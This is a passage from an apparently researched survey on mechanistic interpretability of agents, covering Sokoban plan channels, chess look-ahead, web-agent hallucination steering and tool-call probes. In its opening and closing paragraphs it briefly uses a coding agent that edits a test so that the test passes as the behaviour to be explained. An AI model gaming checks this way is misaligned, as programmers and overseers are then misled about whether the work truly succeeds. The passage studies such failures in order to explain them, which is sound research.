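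The test of a circuit should include steps where the agent does the wrong thing, since people most want those explained. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, found that circuits for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 matched the model's answer on 97% to 99% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. Adding 63 attention heads at particular positions to the best-known circuit raised the share of the model's errors it reproduced from 14% to 75%. A circuit could therefore pass at all three lengths on steps where the agent obeys the programmer, but still leave out whatever makes the agent edit the test.

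## Game-playing agents whose planning has been traced from the inside

Researchers have come closest to explaining an agent's whole run in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. It has 1.29 million parameters, far fewer than current language models. Researchers have found where the network keeps its plan, how it builds the plan from a picture of the board and how it turns the plan into moves. They have also changed what it does by editing the plan.

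### A puzzle game and a network with a memory

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. The levels in these studies are usually 10 squares by 10, with walls around the edge, four boxes and four targets. The agent loses 0.1 points for every move, gains 1 for putting a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level.

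The network is DRC(3,3), short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, a design that *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced. It runs through its three layers three times before every move, in passes called ticks, for a total of nine layers of computation. The network learned by trial and error over two billion moves, with no built-in model of the game's rules or procedure for searching ahead.

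Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. The network carries these 96 grids, its hidden state, from tick to tick and from move to move. A standard language-model agent carries no such state between steps, so it has to work from its context each time.

The layers are convolutional, which means that the new number at a square depends on a small patch of squares around it. The weights for that patch, called a kernel, are the same everywhere on the board. Leaving out some details, a layer updates its hidden state $h$ as follows:

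$$h \approx o \odot \tanh(\mu + i \odot j), \qquad o = \tanh\big(W_e * e + W_1 * h_{\text{below}} + W_2 * h_{\text{prev}} + b\big).$$

Here $e$ is the encoded picture of the board, $h_{\text{below}}$ is the state of the layer below, and $h_{\text{prev}}$ is the layer's own state one tick earlier. The $W$s are kernels, $*$ applies a kernel across the board, and $\odot$ multiplies two grids square by square. The network calculates $i$ and $j$ in much the same way as $o$, while $\mu$ and $b$ are constants. This simplified equation omits a further memory term in the full network. Replacing that term with its average lowered performance by about 21%, so it matters on some levels.

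### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels and found the plan in 59 of them, which they call path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box right from that square. Twenty of the path channels record pushes, ten record the player's own steps, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the player, eight pick out the next move, and 21 are unlabeled because the researchers couldn't tell what they do.

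The network builds a route from both ends. Kernels that read the picture of the board put values into the path channels at squares next to the boxes, the player and the targets. Extension kernels then lengthen these pieces. For "box right", one kernel copies a value one square to the right and another copies it one square to the left, so a route can also grow backwards from a target. Turn kernels copy a value from one direction's channel into another's, for example from "down" to "right". They have smaller weights than the extension kernels, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight.

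Walls and targets contribute negative values, which stop a route from running through them. The extension kernels also spread negative values, which lets the network abandon a dead end. On one 20-by-20 level, a route growing back from the target went up at a junction, turned right and hit a wall. The negative value at the wall spread back along the route and weakened it, and a different route from the junction replaced it. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept a route that ran straight through the wall.

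When a box has two possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions reduce each other's values at the same square, and the strongest suppresses the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. When they removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

A plan can also use the same square twice, for example when one box has to move right from it soon and another has to move down from it later. The short-term "right" channel then blocks the short-term "down" channel. Long-term channels, which cover roughly 10 to 50 moves ahead, hold the later push and don't take part in this competition. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the block ends and the long-term channel passes "down" to the short-term one.

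The last stage turns the plan into a move. The network copies the planned pushes into the channels for the player's steps, shifting them by one square because the player stands behind the box. Four channels then pick out the step at the player's current square, and four more spread that step across the whole grid, where the output layers read it.

### One small level

In an invented four-by-four room, the box is in row 2, column 2, the target is in the bottom right corner, and the player stands directly above the box. The box can reach the target by going down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice.

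Early on, the box's square has similar values for "down" and "right", and there are short pieces of route next to the target. Over the next few ticks the pieces grow towards each other. From row 4, the route can't continue down because of the wall, so a turn kernel carries it to the right, where it meets the piece growing back from the target. The other route forms in the same way. On a similar level that Taufeeque and colleagues analysed, "down" reinforced itself slightly more than "right", and the competition at the box's square was over by the end of the second move. The losing route then fades, which leaves this plan:

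| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | | Player | | |
| Row 2 | | Box: push down | | |
| Row 3 | | Push down | | |
| Row 4 | | Push right | Push right | Target |

The player pushes down twice, walks left and down to get behind the box, and pushes right twice. After each push, the kernels that detect the player and the boxes erase the completed entry, and the rest of the plan stays in the hidden state. One plan and one rule for updating it therefore explain all six moves. Six separate circuits, each traced from a picture of the board to a move, would contain the same information but wouldn't show that the moves come from a single plan.

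### Removing the memory of the plan

If the path channels carry the plan from move to move, the network should do badly without their memory. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by setting a channel's earlier value to zero and letting the network recompute it from the current board, so the channel could still react to the board but couldn't store anything. Removing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, while removing the memory of the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the rate fell by 41.3%.

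This experiment comes closer to testing a whole explanation than most circuit experiments do. The network played complete levels, so any mistake affected the boards it saw later. The 10.5% figure shows that a network whose only lasting memory is in the path channels can still solve most of the levels it solved before. But the path channels can't be the whole explanation, because then the figure would be close to zero.

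### What earlier probes had found

Two earlier studies had used probes to read the plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Each prediction used only the network's activations at that square. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and the arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

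Bush and colleagues then tried to steer the agent onto the longer of two routes. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and 200 more with a short and a long route for pushing a box. At every move, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction that pointed along the long route, until the agent had taken it. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. When they edited the top layer, 98.8% of attempts succeeded on the agent-route levels and 80.6% on the box-route levels. With directions from untrained probes, 27.8% and 4.1% succeeded.

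In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used harder, standard levels. Their probe for box pushes predicted at least 90% of moves up to 50 moves ahead. It also explained why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, mostly in the first few moves of a level, even though every move lowers its score. The plan was worse than usual when these circles began and improved about 60% faster during them than during other moves. Making the network wait for six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent evidently walks in circles to give itself time to plan.

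Someone who saw only the moves might well call this pacing a mistake. It is a good example of a mechanism explaining behaviour across a whole trajectory, since no single move shows that the agent is gaining time.

The path channels gave researchers finer control than the probes did. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels at 10,000 moments and counted how often they could make the agent take a different move of their choosing. The table compares the results with the best-case scores from the 2024 probes.

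| What the researchers edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move across the grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that pick out the next move | 98.9% |
| Path channels for boxes | 86.3% |
| Probe directions for boxes | 82.5% |
| Path channels for the player | 53.2% |
| Probe directions for the player | 20.7% |

The channels for the player scored lower because they matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The probes may also have hidden competing plans. In 2024 the researchers found no sign that the network held several plans at once or could choose between them, but the later study found two routes side by side and the weights through which they compete. A probe that assigns one direction to each square would tend to miss the second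 route.

### Where the explanation predicts and where it stops

The weights also explain failures. The network can play on larger boards than it trained on if a small probe replaces its output layers, but it fails on some simple large levels. For example, it can solve a zigzag corridor on boards up to 15 by 15 squares, but no larger. The values in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. If a route kept 90% of its strength with each added square, it would have 35% left after 10 squares and about 1.5% after 40.

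This suggests strengthening the kernels that update the hidden state. Multiplying them by 1.2 turns the 90% in the example into 108%, so the route no longer fades. In the real network, that factor let the agent solve zigzag levels up to 25 squares by 25 and a 40-by-40 version of the level with the dead end. The paper's main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40-by-40 result, but the appendix gives 1.2 and shows that at 1.4 the plan gets stuck in a loop while the values elsewhere change at random. The explanation therefore led to a repair that works, but only within narrow limits.

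Researchers also used the mechanism to test whether the agent prefers short routes or takes whichever route connects first. The path channels don't record how long a route is, and short routes usually win because they connect first. A preference for short routes would also fit the agent's usual behaviour, since it nearly always pushes a box along the shortest route and its training penalised every move. Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with a half-built route of 13 squares and another of 7, each two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. The "connects first" description is as simple as the other and also holds in cases that ordinary levels never produce, but watching the agent play would hardly have suggested it.

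The same structure appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points. An automatic labelling method found between 28 and 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original. The method's F1 score for recovering the hand-labelled channels, which combines missed and false labels, was only 73.7%. The kernels that extend routes appeared in all four, and most showed the winner-takes-all pattern. So the mechanism isn't an accident of one training run, although all five networks have the same design and play the same game.

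The agent sometimes carries out part of its plan for one box, moves on to another and then returns, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain when it switches. Moving the player or an obstacle slightly can also change the chosen route for no visible reason. Their explanation covers how the network makes and follows a route for a box, but not the order in which it works on the boxes across a whole level.

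### Look-ahead in chess and maze networks

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but they used the network alone. It is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token and rates the possible moves in one forward pass. They picked 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't.

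"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" looks for traces of the third move in the best line of play, which is the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activations on the square where that move would land lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a drop in probability from 50% to roughly 13%. Replacing them on the most important unrelated square lowered the log-odds by 0.55. A probe could read the third move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. One attention head passed information from the third move's square back to the first move's square.

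*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended this to the fifth and seventh moves, where the signal gets weaker. The network also considers alternative lines, and damaging the squares of one line often made it choose the other. But the mechanism depends on the type of puzzle, so a catalogue of circuits would need several entries for look-ahead in chess. The attention head from the earlier study, for example, matters most when the opponent captures on the square that the first move reached, and much less otherwise.

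A correct account of a circuit can also lead to a wrong prediction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found thousands of puzzles where Leela's middle layers had the right move but its final output didn't. In these positions the look-ahead worked much as usual, but the later layers favoured safe play, and most of the lost solutions involved sacrificing a piece. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Someone who had traced only the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted that Leela would play the winning move.

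In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that learned to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy, against 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Eleven channels tracked the cheese's position. In 40% of mazes, replacing their values with those from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the most likely move at the square where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. This fell to 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value was often enough to send the agent to a different part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself redirected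 the agent more effectively than any of these edits, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

The chess and maze networks have been explained less thoroughly than the Sokoban agent. The chess studies cover single positions, and the maze study found what represents a goal but not how the network computes a route to it.

### Look-ahead in language models

Studies of language models have mostly found plans that reach only a few steps ahead. In *Unlocking the Future*, Men, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained two models with 7 billion parameters on Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking coloured blocks. The models completed about 60% of the hardest plans, which had six steps. At each step, attention drew mainly on the description of the goal and on the most recent steps. Probes could read a few of the coming choices from the middle and upper layers, but were less accurate for choices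 further ahead. The probes also became less accurate at reading the blocks' current positions as the plan went on. The models were always given the correct earlier steps, so the study doesn't show what happens to a plan after a mistake.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) probed an agent based on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Its best probe identified the next action correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. All of the next five actions were correct 7.3% of the time, and all of the next seven 3.8%. These rates are far above chance, which is less than 0.01% for seven actions, but they suggest a rough intention rather than a planned route. They aren't directly comparable with the Sokoban figure of 90% at 50 moves, which measures single pushes rather than complete sequences. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*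 (2026) similarly found no precise overall plan in a model's activations early in a chain of thought.

Probe results like these don't prove planning, because a probe can predict many of a model's future tokens even when the task takes no planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model writing the even numbers in order. The paper proposes a causal standard, under which a model plans for a later word only if its representation of that word causes it to write the words that lead there. The Sokoban plan and Haiku's planned rhymes meet a standard of this kind, because editing the plan changed what came next. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that whether a language model forms a distinct place for its plan depends on its size and design, even when probes can find information about the plan.

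### What made whole episodes explicable

The Sokoban network keeps its plan in known channels, laid out like the board, and reads the same channels when it makes the next move. Explaining one move therefore also explains what the next move starts from. Supporters of chaining single-step explanations want this kind of link between steps. In a language-model agent, the link is the text of the context.

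The game's world is also small and deterministic. A push always has the same result, so when a run's probability is factorised, each environment factor is 1 for the board that follows and 0 for every other board. The network even contains part of the game's rules, in kernels that move a value to the square where a push would leave the box. Researchers can replay any level as often as they like and know that a change in the outcome came from their edit. A coding agent's sandbox has some of these advantages, although it has vastly more possible files than the game has boards, and the live web has none of them.

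The analysis also rests on weights, which are the same for every board, square and tick. A statement about a kernel therefore holds even for untested boards, whereas an attribution graph holds for only one prompt. The network can still behave differently on different boards, as the fading routes show, but the weights explained that change as well. Researchers can state only a few language model mechanisms as general rules, such as copying by induction heads.

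The network's small size also helped. Two or three people can inspect 96 channels by hand, and the convolutional design ties every number to a visible square. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and no board to lay them out on. This looks like a difference in degree, and even at the smaller scale Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't label 21 of their 96 channels.

### Whether a written plan can stand in for the hidden state

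Language-model agents often write plans down. Like the path channels, a written plan stays in one place, and later steps can read it, and people can see what it contains without a probe. *AGI Maze as a Benchmark Framework for World-Modeling Agents* (2026) tested an agent that writes notes about what it has explored and what to do next before making a move. The notes recorded its position, the chest it had found and its upcoming actions. With twice the usual number of steps allowed, GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did considerably better with notes than without on one set of mazes, while smaller models still scored zero.

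The improvement doesn't show that the notes worked as a plan, because writing them also gives the model many more forward passes before each move. The Sokoban agent benefited from extra passes it got just by walking in circles. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could let the model write its notes and then delete them before it moves. If the improvement remains, it came from the extra passes rather than the content of the notes.

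Even a written plan that the agent does use differs from a hidden state in ways that matter for chaining explanations of single steps. The Sokoban network's path channels drop each push once the agent has made it, while a written plan stays the same until the agent rewrites it, and outdated versions may remain in the context. Eight channels turn the Sokoban plan into a move. In a language model, working out what a sentence such as "fix the century rule, then rerun the tests" requires at step 14 takes a large part of the network, and nobody has traced that computation. An agent can also write a good plan and act on something else. In the stock-trading experiments, several models stated the right goal but kept the wrong shares. Similarly, Leela's middle layers found a winning move that its output left out.

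The Sokoban experiments show how to measure whether the coding agent relies on its written plan. A researcher would delete the plan from the context in one set of runs, and in others delete an equal amount of unrelated text or a random part of the plan. If the agent relies on the plan, its performance should drop a lot when the plan is missing and only a little in the other runs, as in Sokoban.

Another test is to edit the plan in a coding agent's notes and see whether the agent follows the new one. The new plan should be as good as the original, such as repairing two independent faults in the opposite order. An agent that ignores a bad plan may have noticed that it is bad, so the result wouldn't prove that it ignores its notes in general. In Sokoban, once Taufeeque and colleagues stopped pushing the network towards a worse plan, it usually found a better one and followed that. If the agent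 follows the new order in about 86% of runs, the rate at which edits to the box channels worked in Sokoban, it would be taking its plan from the text. If it follows the new order only half the time, as expected by chance, the notes are a by-product of a decision made elsewhere.

Sokoban would be a good place to start, since researchers know what a plan looks like there. *SokoBench* (2026) already tests reasoning models on long, simple corridor levels to find out when they begin to make invalid moves. On the same levels that the small network solves with its path channels, a researcher could have a language model write its route as a list of pushes, then change one push and see whether the model's later moves follow the change.

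## What interpretability tools found inside working language-model agents

A language-model agent on a live website has none of the advantages that made it possible to explain the Sokoban network's play. In a November 2026 study, Aghzal and colleagues used most of the field's standard tools to study one kind of error in such an agent. They could predict the error and often prevent it, but its cause remained largely unexplained.

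### A search box that doesn't exist

The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and worked on tasks from the benchmark Online-Mind2Web. At each step it read the task, up to three of its own previous steps, a simplified copy of the web page and a list of the actions available there. It then had to write one sentence of thought and copy an action from the list. Instructions in capital letters prohibited any other choice. Each action contains a selector, the text that identifies one element of the page, such as a link or a button. The researchers counted an action as a hallucination if it wasn't in the list. In 300 episodes of at most ten steps each, the agent took 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of them were hallucinations.

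One task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of CarMax, an American used-car dealer. The agent tried to type into a search box, but the list contained none. It could have clicked the "Shop" link at the top of the page, which opens the inventory. In most of the errors, the agent likewise named a missing element, such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", that would have suited its purpose on many other sites.

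To see how the model arrives at such a word, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's vector into a word as though the network ended there. In the hallucinated steps, layers 21 to 27, the last seven of the network's 28, settled on "Search", "Enter", "Find" or "Explore". At layer 24, the Chinese word for "search" often appeared before the English one. In valid steps, the same layers settled on text from the actual page. The model apparently forms a general idea of what to do next and, when it goes wrong, outputs a word for that action without matching it to the page.

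### Looking for the responsible components

The researchers first tested components one at a time, at the point where the agent begins to write the selector's text. In steps where the agent had chosen correctly, they multiplied each MLP's output by ten and, separately, added noise to each attention head. Most of these changes had little effect. A few produced invalid actions, such as a meaningless string of letters and zeros, but these did not resemble the agent's natural errors, which were well-formed phrases like "Search make, model, or keyword".

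The researchers then changed components in groups, trying more than 40 combinations. The best one tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It fixed 8.9% of the hallucinations and broke 2.4% of the valid actions. Given the agent's mix of hallucinated and valid steps, that would lower the share of hallucinations from 32.6% to about 31%. Also tripling the output of the heads in layer 27 broke 27.6% of the valid actions.

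These experiments found no short list of components that could serve as the circuit for a step in a chain. They are weaker evidence that no circuit exists, because tripling everything a layer's heads write is a crude intervention that also amplifies output unrelated to the step, and the study didn't build attribution graphs.

### Two sources for the same choice

To test which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers took steps where the agent had written "Search" and added noise to one part of the prompt at a time. The probability of "Search" was still 0.67 with noise in the task description, but fell to 0.33 with noise in the list of actions. Restoring the original activations raised it by up to 0.36, but the largest increase came at the last layer, where restoring the activations almost amounts to restoring the answer. So the list matters, but the experiment doesn't show which computation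 used it or what about the list led the agent to "Search".

In valid steps, the same kind of noise changed the agent's decision only when the list was the sole source of the selector. In half of the valid steps, the agent had already used that selector in an earlier step and could recover the text from the record of its own actions.

Two steps with the same output and similar prompts can therefore depend on different parts of the prompt, so a researcher can't reuse the explanation of one for the other without checking. But copying from an earlier step is also the type of link that chaining relies on. If the agent at step 4 copies a selector from step 3, the explanation of step 4 leads back to step 3, which the researcher can explain next. The coding agent might similarly take the name of the test file from a directory listing or from a command it had typed itself, and a researcher would have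 to run an experiment on that step to find out which.

Aghzal and colleagues also tried to build matched pairs of runs. After the agent chose a valid action, they removed that action from the list and let the agent choose again. It hallucinated in only 38% of cases, so for most steps this method doesn't yield the contrast that activation patching needs. When both runs continued, they chose the same element at the next step in only 28% of pairs, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words.

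The researchers don't report how much two unaltered runs on a live site would have diverged, so some of the divergence may have nothing to do with the edit. The divergence also doesn't affect the first step, where the two prompts differ only in one missing entry. It does rule out patching activations from a later step of one run into the same step of the other, because the model no longer faces the same problem in both.

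### Predicting the error and steering away from it

Probes did much better. The researchers trained them at the end of the prompt, the start of the selector and the start of the selector's text. At the end of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, a probe on layer 18 predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 80%. Probes at the two later points were more accurate.

Aghzal and colleagues take this to mean that the model has already committed itself before it starts writing, perhaps because of context from previous steps. The probe may instead be detecting pages with no obvious next element. Sampling many actions from the same prompt would help separate these explanations. If some samples are valid and others are hallucinated, activations at the end of the prompt can't distinguish them, because those activations are the same for every sample.

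For steering, the researchers turned the probe's weights into a direction:

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma\rVert}.$$

Here $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\sigma$ measures how much each activation varied in the training data. The minus sign makes the direction point towards valid actions. The best version added this direction at layer 17, at the start of the selector. The researchers then changed the prompt's list of actions from JSON to a numbered list and asked the agent to answer in the new format. They kept the tasks, selectors and steering direction the same.

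| Steering strength | JSON list: errors fixed | JSON list: valid actions broken | Numbered list: errors fixed | Numbered list: valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

If the best result in the original format held for every step, the hallucination rate would fall from 32.6% to about 10%. Assuming errors are independent, the chance of a seven-step run with no hallucinations would rise from about 6% to 49%. But the rates are for single steps, and the study doesn't report whether a steered agent completes more tasks. An action counts as "fixed" if it appears in the list, whether or not it helps. The sample also seems small, since all the published rates for the original format fit a set of 41 errors, 35 of which the best setting fixed.

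Steering at the end of the prompt was much less effective. At best it fixed 41.5% of errors and broke 10.8% of valid actions, so the earliest point where a probe can detect an error isn't the best place to correct it.

The drop from 85.4% to 58.1% shows that the direction represents something about the JSON format as well as the error. This is a problem for reusing a direction across steps, as it was when directions changed meaning during a conversation. A coding agent reads source files, logs and test reports in a single run, and a direction fitted on one of these may be only half as useful on another.

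The last tool was a ready-made sparse autoencoder for the same model, with 131,072 features. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid steps mostly promoted words unrelated to the error. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that autoencoders trained on ordinary text miss concepts that arise only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal, and they call for training autoencoders on agents' runs. They may be right, but they examined only layer 27, and the probes had worked best at layers 17 and 18.

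### How much depends on the model and the error

The study covers one model with 7 billion parameters and one type of failure. Aghzal and colleagues argue that other agents pose the same difficulties. Tool-calling agents, for example, can fail through a poor choice of tool that later steps can't repair. They base this argument on failures other people have observed, not on further experiments inside models. They also mention that leading models invent page elements too when limited to clicking, scrolling, typing and hovering. So the error isn't limited to small models, although a larger model may make it for different reasons.

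A study of a model of nearly the same size had far more success, which suggests that the kind of decision matters more than the model's size. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, asked how Qwen3-8B decides whether to call a tool or reply in words. The model begins every tool call with the same special token, so the first token it writes determines which it does. They built 500 pairs of prompts, each differing in a single verb, and kept only pairs where the verb changed the outcome. For example, the model called the tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it.

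The researchers replaced the activations from a "discuss" prompt with those from its "write" counterpart at layer 24, at the last position of the prompt, and this restored the tool call in every case. They then averaged the difference between the two sets of activations over 300 pairs. Adding this tool-call vector made the model call the tool on all the held-out "discuss" prompts, and subtracting it prevented the call on all the "write" prompts. The vector also controlled every decision in tests with web search, databases and email, once they had adjusted its length for each.

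They could also partly explain where the decision to call a tool comes from. The template that tells the model how to format a tool call creates a strong tendency to make one. With a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 0.85. Verbs such as "discuss" activate features that signal that no tool is needed, which lowers the probability to 0.004. The same pattern appeared in seven models from three families. But a small circuit couldn't reproduce the decision accurately, because the decision depended on computation spread across the network.

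Gong and colleagues also tested the vector inside real multi-turn runs, in which an agent handled customer service for a telephone company. The contexts held 5,385 to 15,690 tokens and 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting the vector stopped 36.7% of the tool calls, and adding it produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the agent would have written text. A random vector of the same length changed 1.5% of decisions when subtracted and none when added.

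These results are the best evidence so far that a mechanism found on short, artificial prompts can still work during an agent's run, but the drop from 100% to 36.7% is large. Subtracting the vector lowered the score of the tool-call token by 5.6 points in the runs and by 7.5 on the matched prompts, so it kept most of its effect in the runs. The runs probably contained other reasons to call a tool, such as the record of earlier calls, which the vector didn't remove. An explanation built on the matched prompts would correctly describe one influence on the decision but omit the others.

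The choice of whether to call a tool has the same two options at every step, while the choice of which element to click has dozens of options that change with each page. No single verb switches the agent from one element to another. This difference matters for chaining, and much of what people want to know about agents involves the second type of choice. The coding agent's choice between running a command and replying to the programmer might have a compact mechanism, while its choice of which file to open might not.

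### Information the model has but doesn't use

Probes can also detect the need for a tool in longer runs, but it's less clear what we can learn from them about the agent. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) took the activations of GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B just before each step of recorded multi-step tasks and passed them through sparse autoencoders. They then trained one probe to predict whether the step required a tool and another to rate the risk of the next tool call.

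The first probe was right 75.3% of the time for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate, but Tatsat and Shater prefer the autoencoder because an auditor can look up which features triggered an alert. In practice, the feature labels are little help. The leading features for GPT-OSS included "mathematical expressions, numbers" and "legal and formal language". The risk probe was right 90.3% of the time, but 89% of the calls were low-risk, so a probe that always answered "low" would have done nearly as well.

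When GPT-OSS replayed 760 episodes, it failed to call a tool at 34.2% of the steps that needed one. The probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions, roughly the same share as it detects among all steps that needed a tool (74%). So the probe seems to detect when a task requires a tool, whether or not the model goes on to call one. This fits its training labels, which recorded the correct action rather than the model's own. The probe is useful for monitoring, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't call the tool.

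Tatsat and Shater also set the top features to zero and found that the probe often changed its answer. For GPT-OSS, removing ten features reversed four of ten predictions. They changed the probe's input but not the model, so the test shows what the probe depends on. They say that testing whether the features control the model's actions would require intervening while the model writes.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses such a probe to intervene. When the probe indicates that a tool is needed, the software writes the opening of the model's response. Agents balanced accuracy and efficiency better this way than when they decided for themselves or reasoned first. The method works because it bypasses the faulty link between the information and the action, but it leaves that link unexplained.

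### Maps in a grid world

The grid-world study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes of 7 to 15 squares a side, where the right answer for every move is known. The researchers tried to decode both the agent's next moves and its representation of the maze. For the maze, they trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was 39% accurate, while a small neural network reached about 76%. The decoded positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares off.

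The researchers then used these maps to explain the agent's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 57.9% would have been right in the decoded one. On this account, many of the mistakes were sensible moves towards a goal that the agent had located wrongly. This type of explanation is attractive for agents because it predicts an action from a goal and a belief.

The evidence that the agent acts on the decoded map is mixed. Overall, the real maze predicted the agent's moves better than the decoded map did (87% against 82.5%), which is odd if the agent was using the map. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to its goal, so many wrong moves would be correct by chance even on a map with random mistakes. In the densest mazes, where only one move is ever right, 37.4% of the wrong moves were correct on the decoded map.

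Interventions didn't settle whether the model uses this map. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a second version of the prompt and patched activations from one version into the other. The agent's choices changed only when they patched all layers at once, either at the tokens that describe the maze or at the token just before the answer. Patching single layers at the positions where the probes had read the map had no effect. The model therefore doesn't necessarily use the map at the positions where probes can read it. Steering the web agent at the end of its prompt similarly had a weak effect.

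The experiment also left out memory, the part of an agent's work that makes chaining hard. The agent saw the whole maze at every move, so it never had to remember anything. The researchers chose this setup because they had found that even leading models do badly when part of the maze is hidden. Their results therefore cover a long series of similar decisions, with little that has to pass from one to the next.

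### Finding the step that went wrong

Researchers who can't trace every step need a way to choose which ones to explain. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, looked for the earliest mistake in transcripts of failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. Seven small open models did poorly when asked directly to find it. On runs that averaged nine steps, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters named the right step 14% of the time at best. A linear probe on the same model's activations found it 48% of the time, close to the 52% that GPT-5.6 Terra, the best of five commercial models, achieved when asked directly.

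Zheng and colleagues say that the models represent the answer internally but don't output it. To test this, they looked for attention heads that tend to attend to the faulty step, and for other heads that influence which step number the model writes. They then fed the step selected by the first group into the second group. This raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 14% to 30%, without any labels for the runs in question. The model already had the information and could use some of it once it reached the right heads.

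On runs that averaged 29 steps, the probe picked the right step only 29% of the time, and the heads' choice raised the model's own accuracy from 7% to 11%. Circuit tracing guided by the probe would target the wrong step in about seven runs out of ten, wasting most of the effort. The way the probe scores steps would still suit live monitoring, because it uses the activations at each step's last token, which contain nothing about how the run ended.

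The models in this study read the runs but took no part in them. Probing such a model can help locate a mistake, but it can't show what happened inside the agent that made it. If the agent ran on an open model, a researcher could use a reader model to choose which step to examine, then trace the agent's own circuits at that step.

*The Why Behind the Action* works with the model that acted, though on text rather than circuits. It splits a run into components $C_1, C_2, \dots$, such as a user's message or a tool's result, and feeds them to the model one by one. The score of each component is the amount by which it raises the log-probability of the final action $a_T$:

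$$g_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1,\dots,C_i) - \log p(a_T \mid C_1,\dots,C_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the probability that the coding agent edits the test is 0.002 just before the note from step 21 and 0.02 just after it. The note's score is then $\log 10$, or about 2.3. In the highest-scoring components, the method removes one sentence at a time and also tries each sentence alone.

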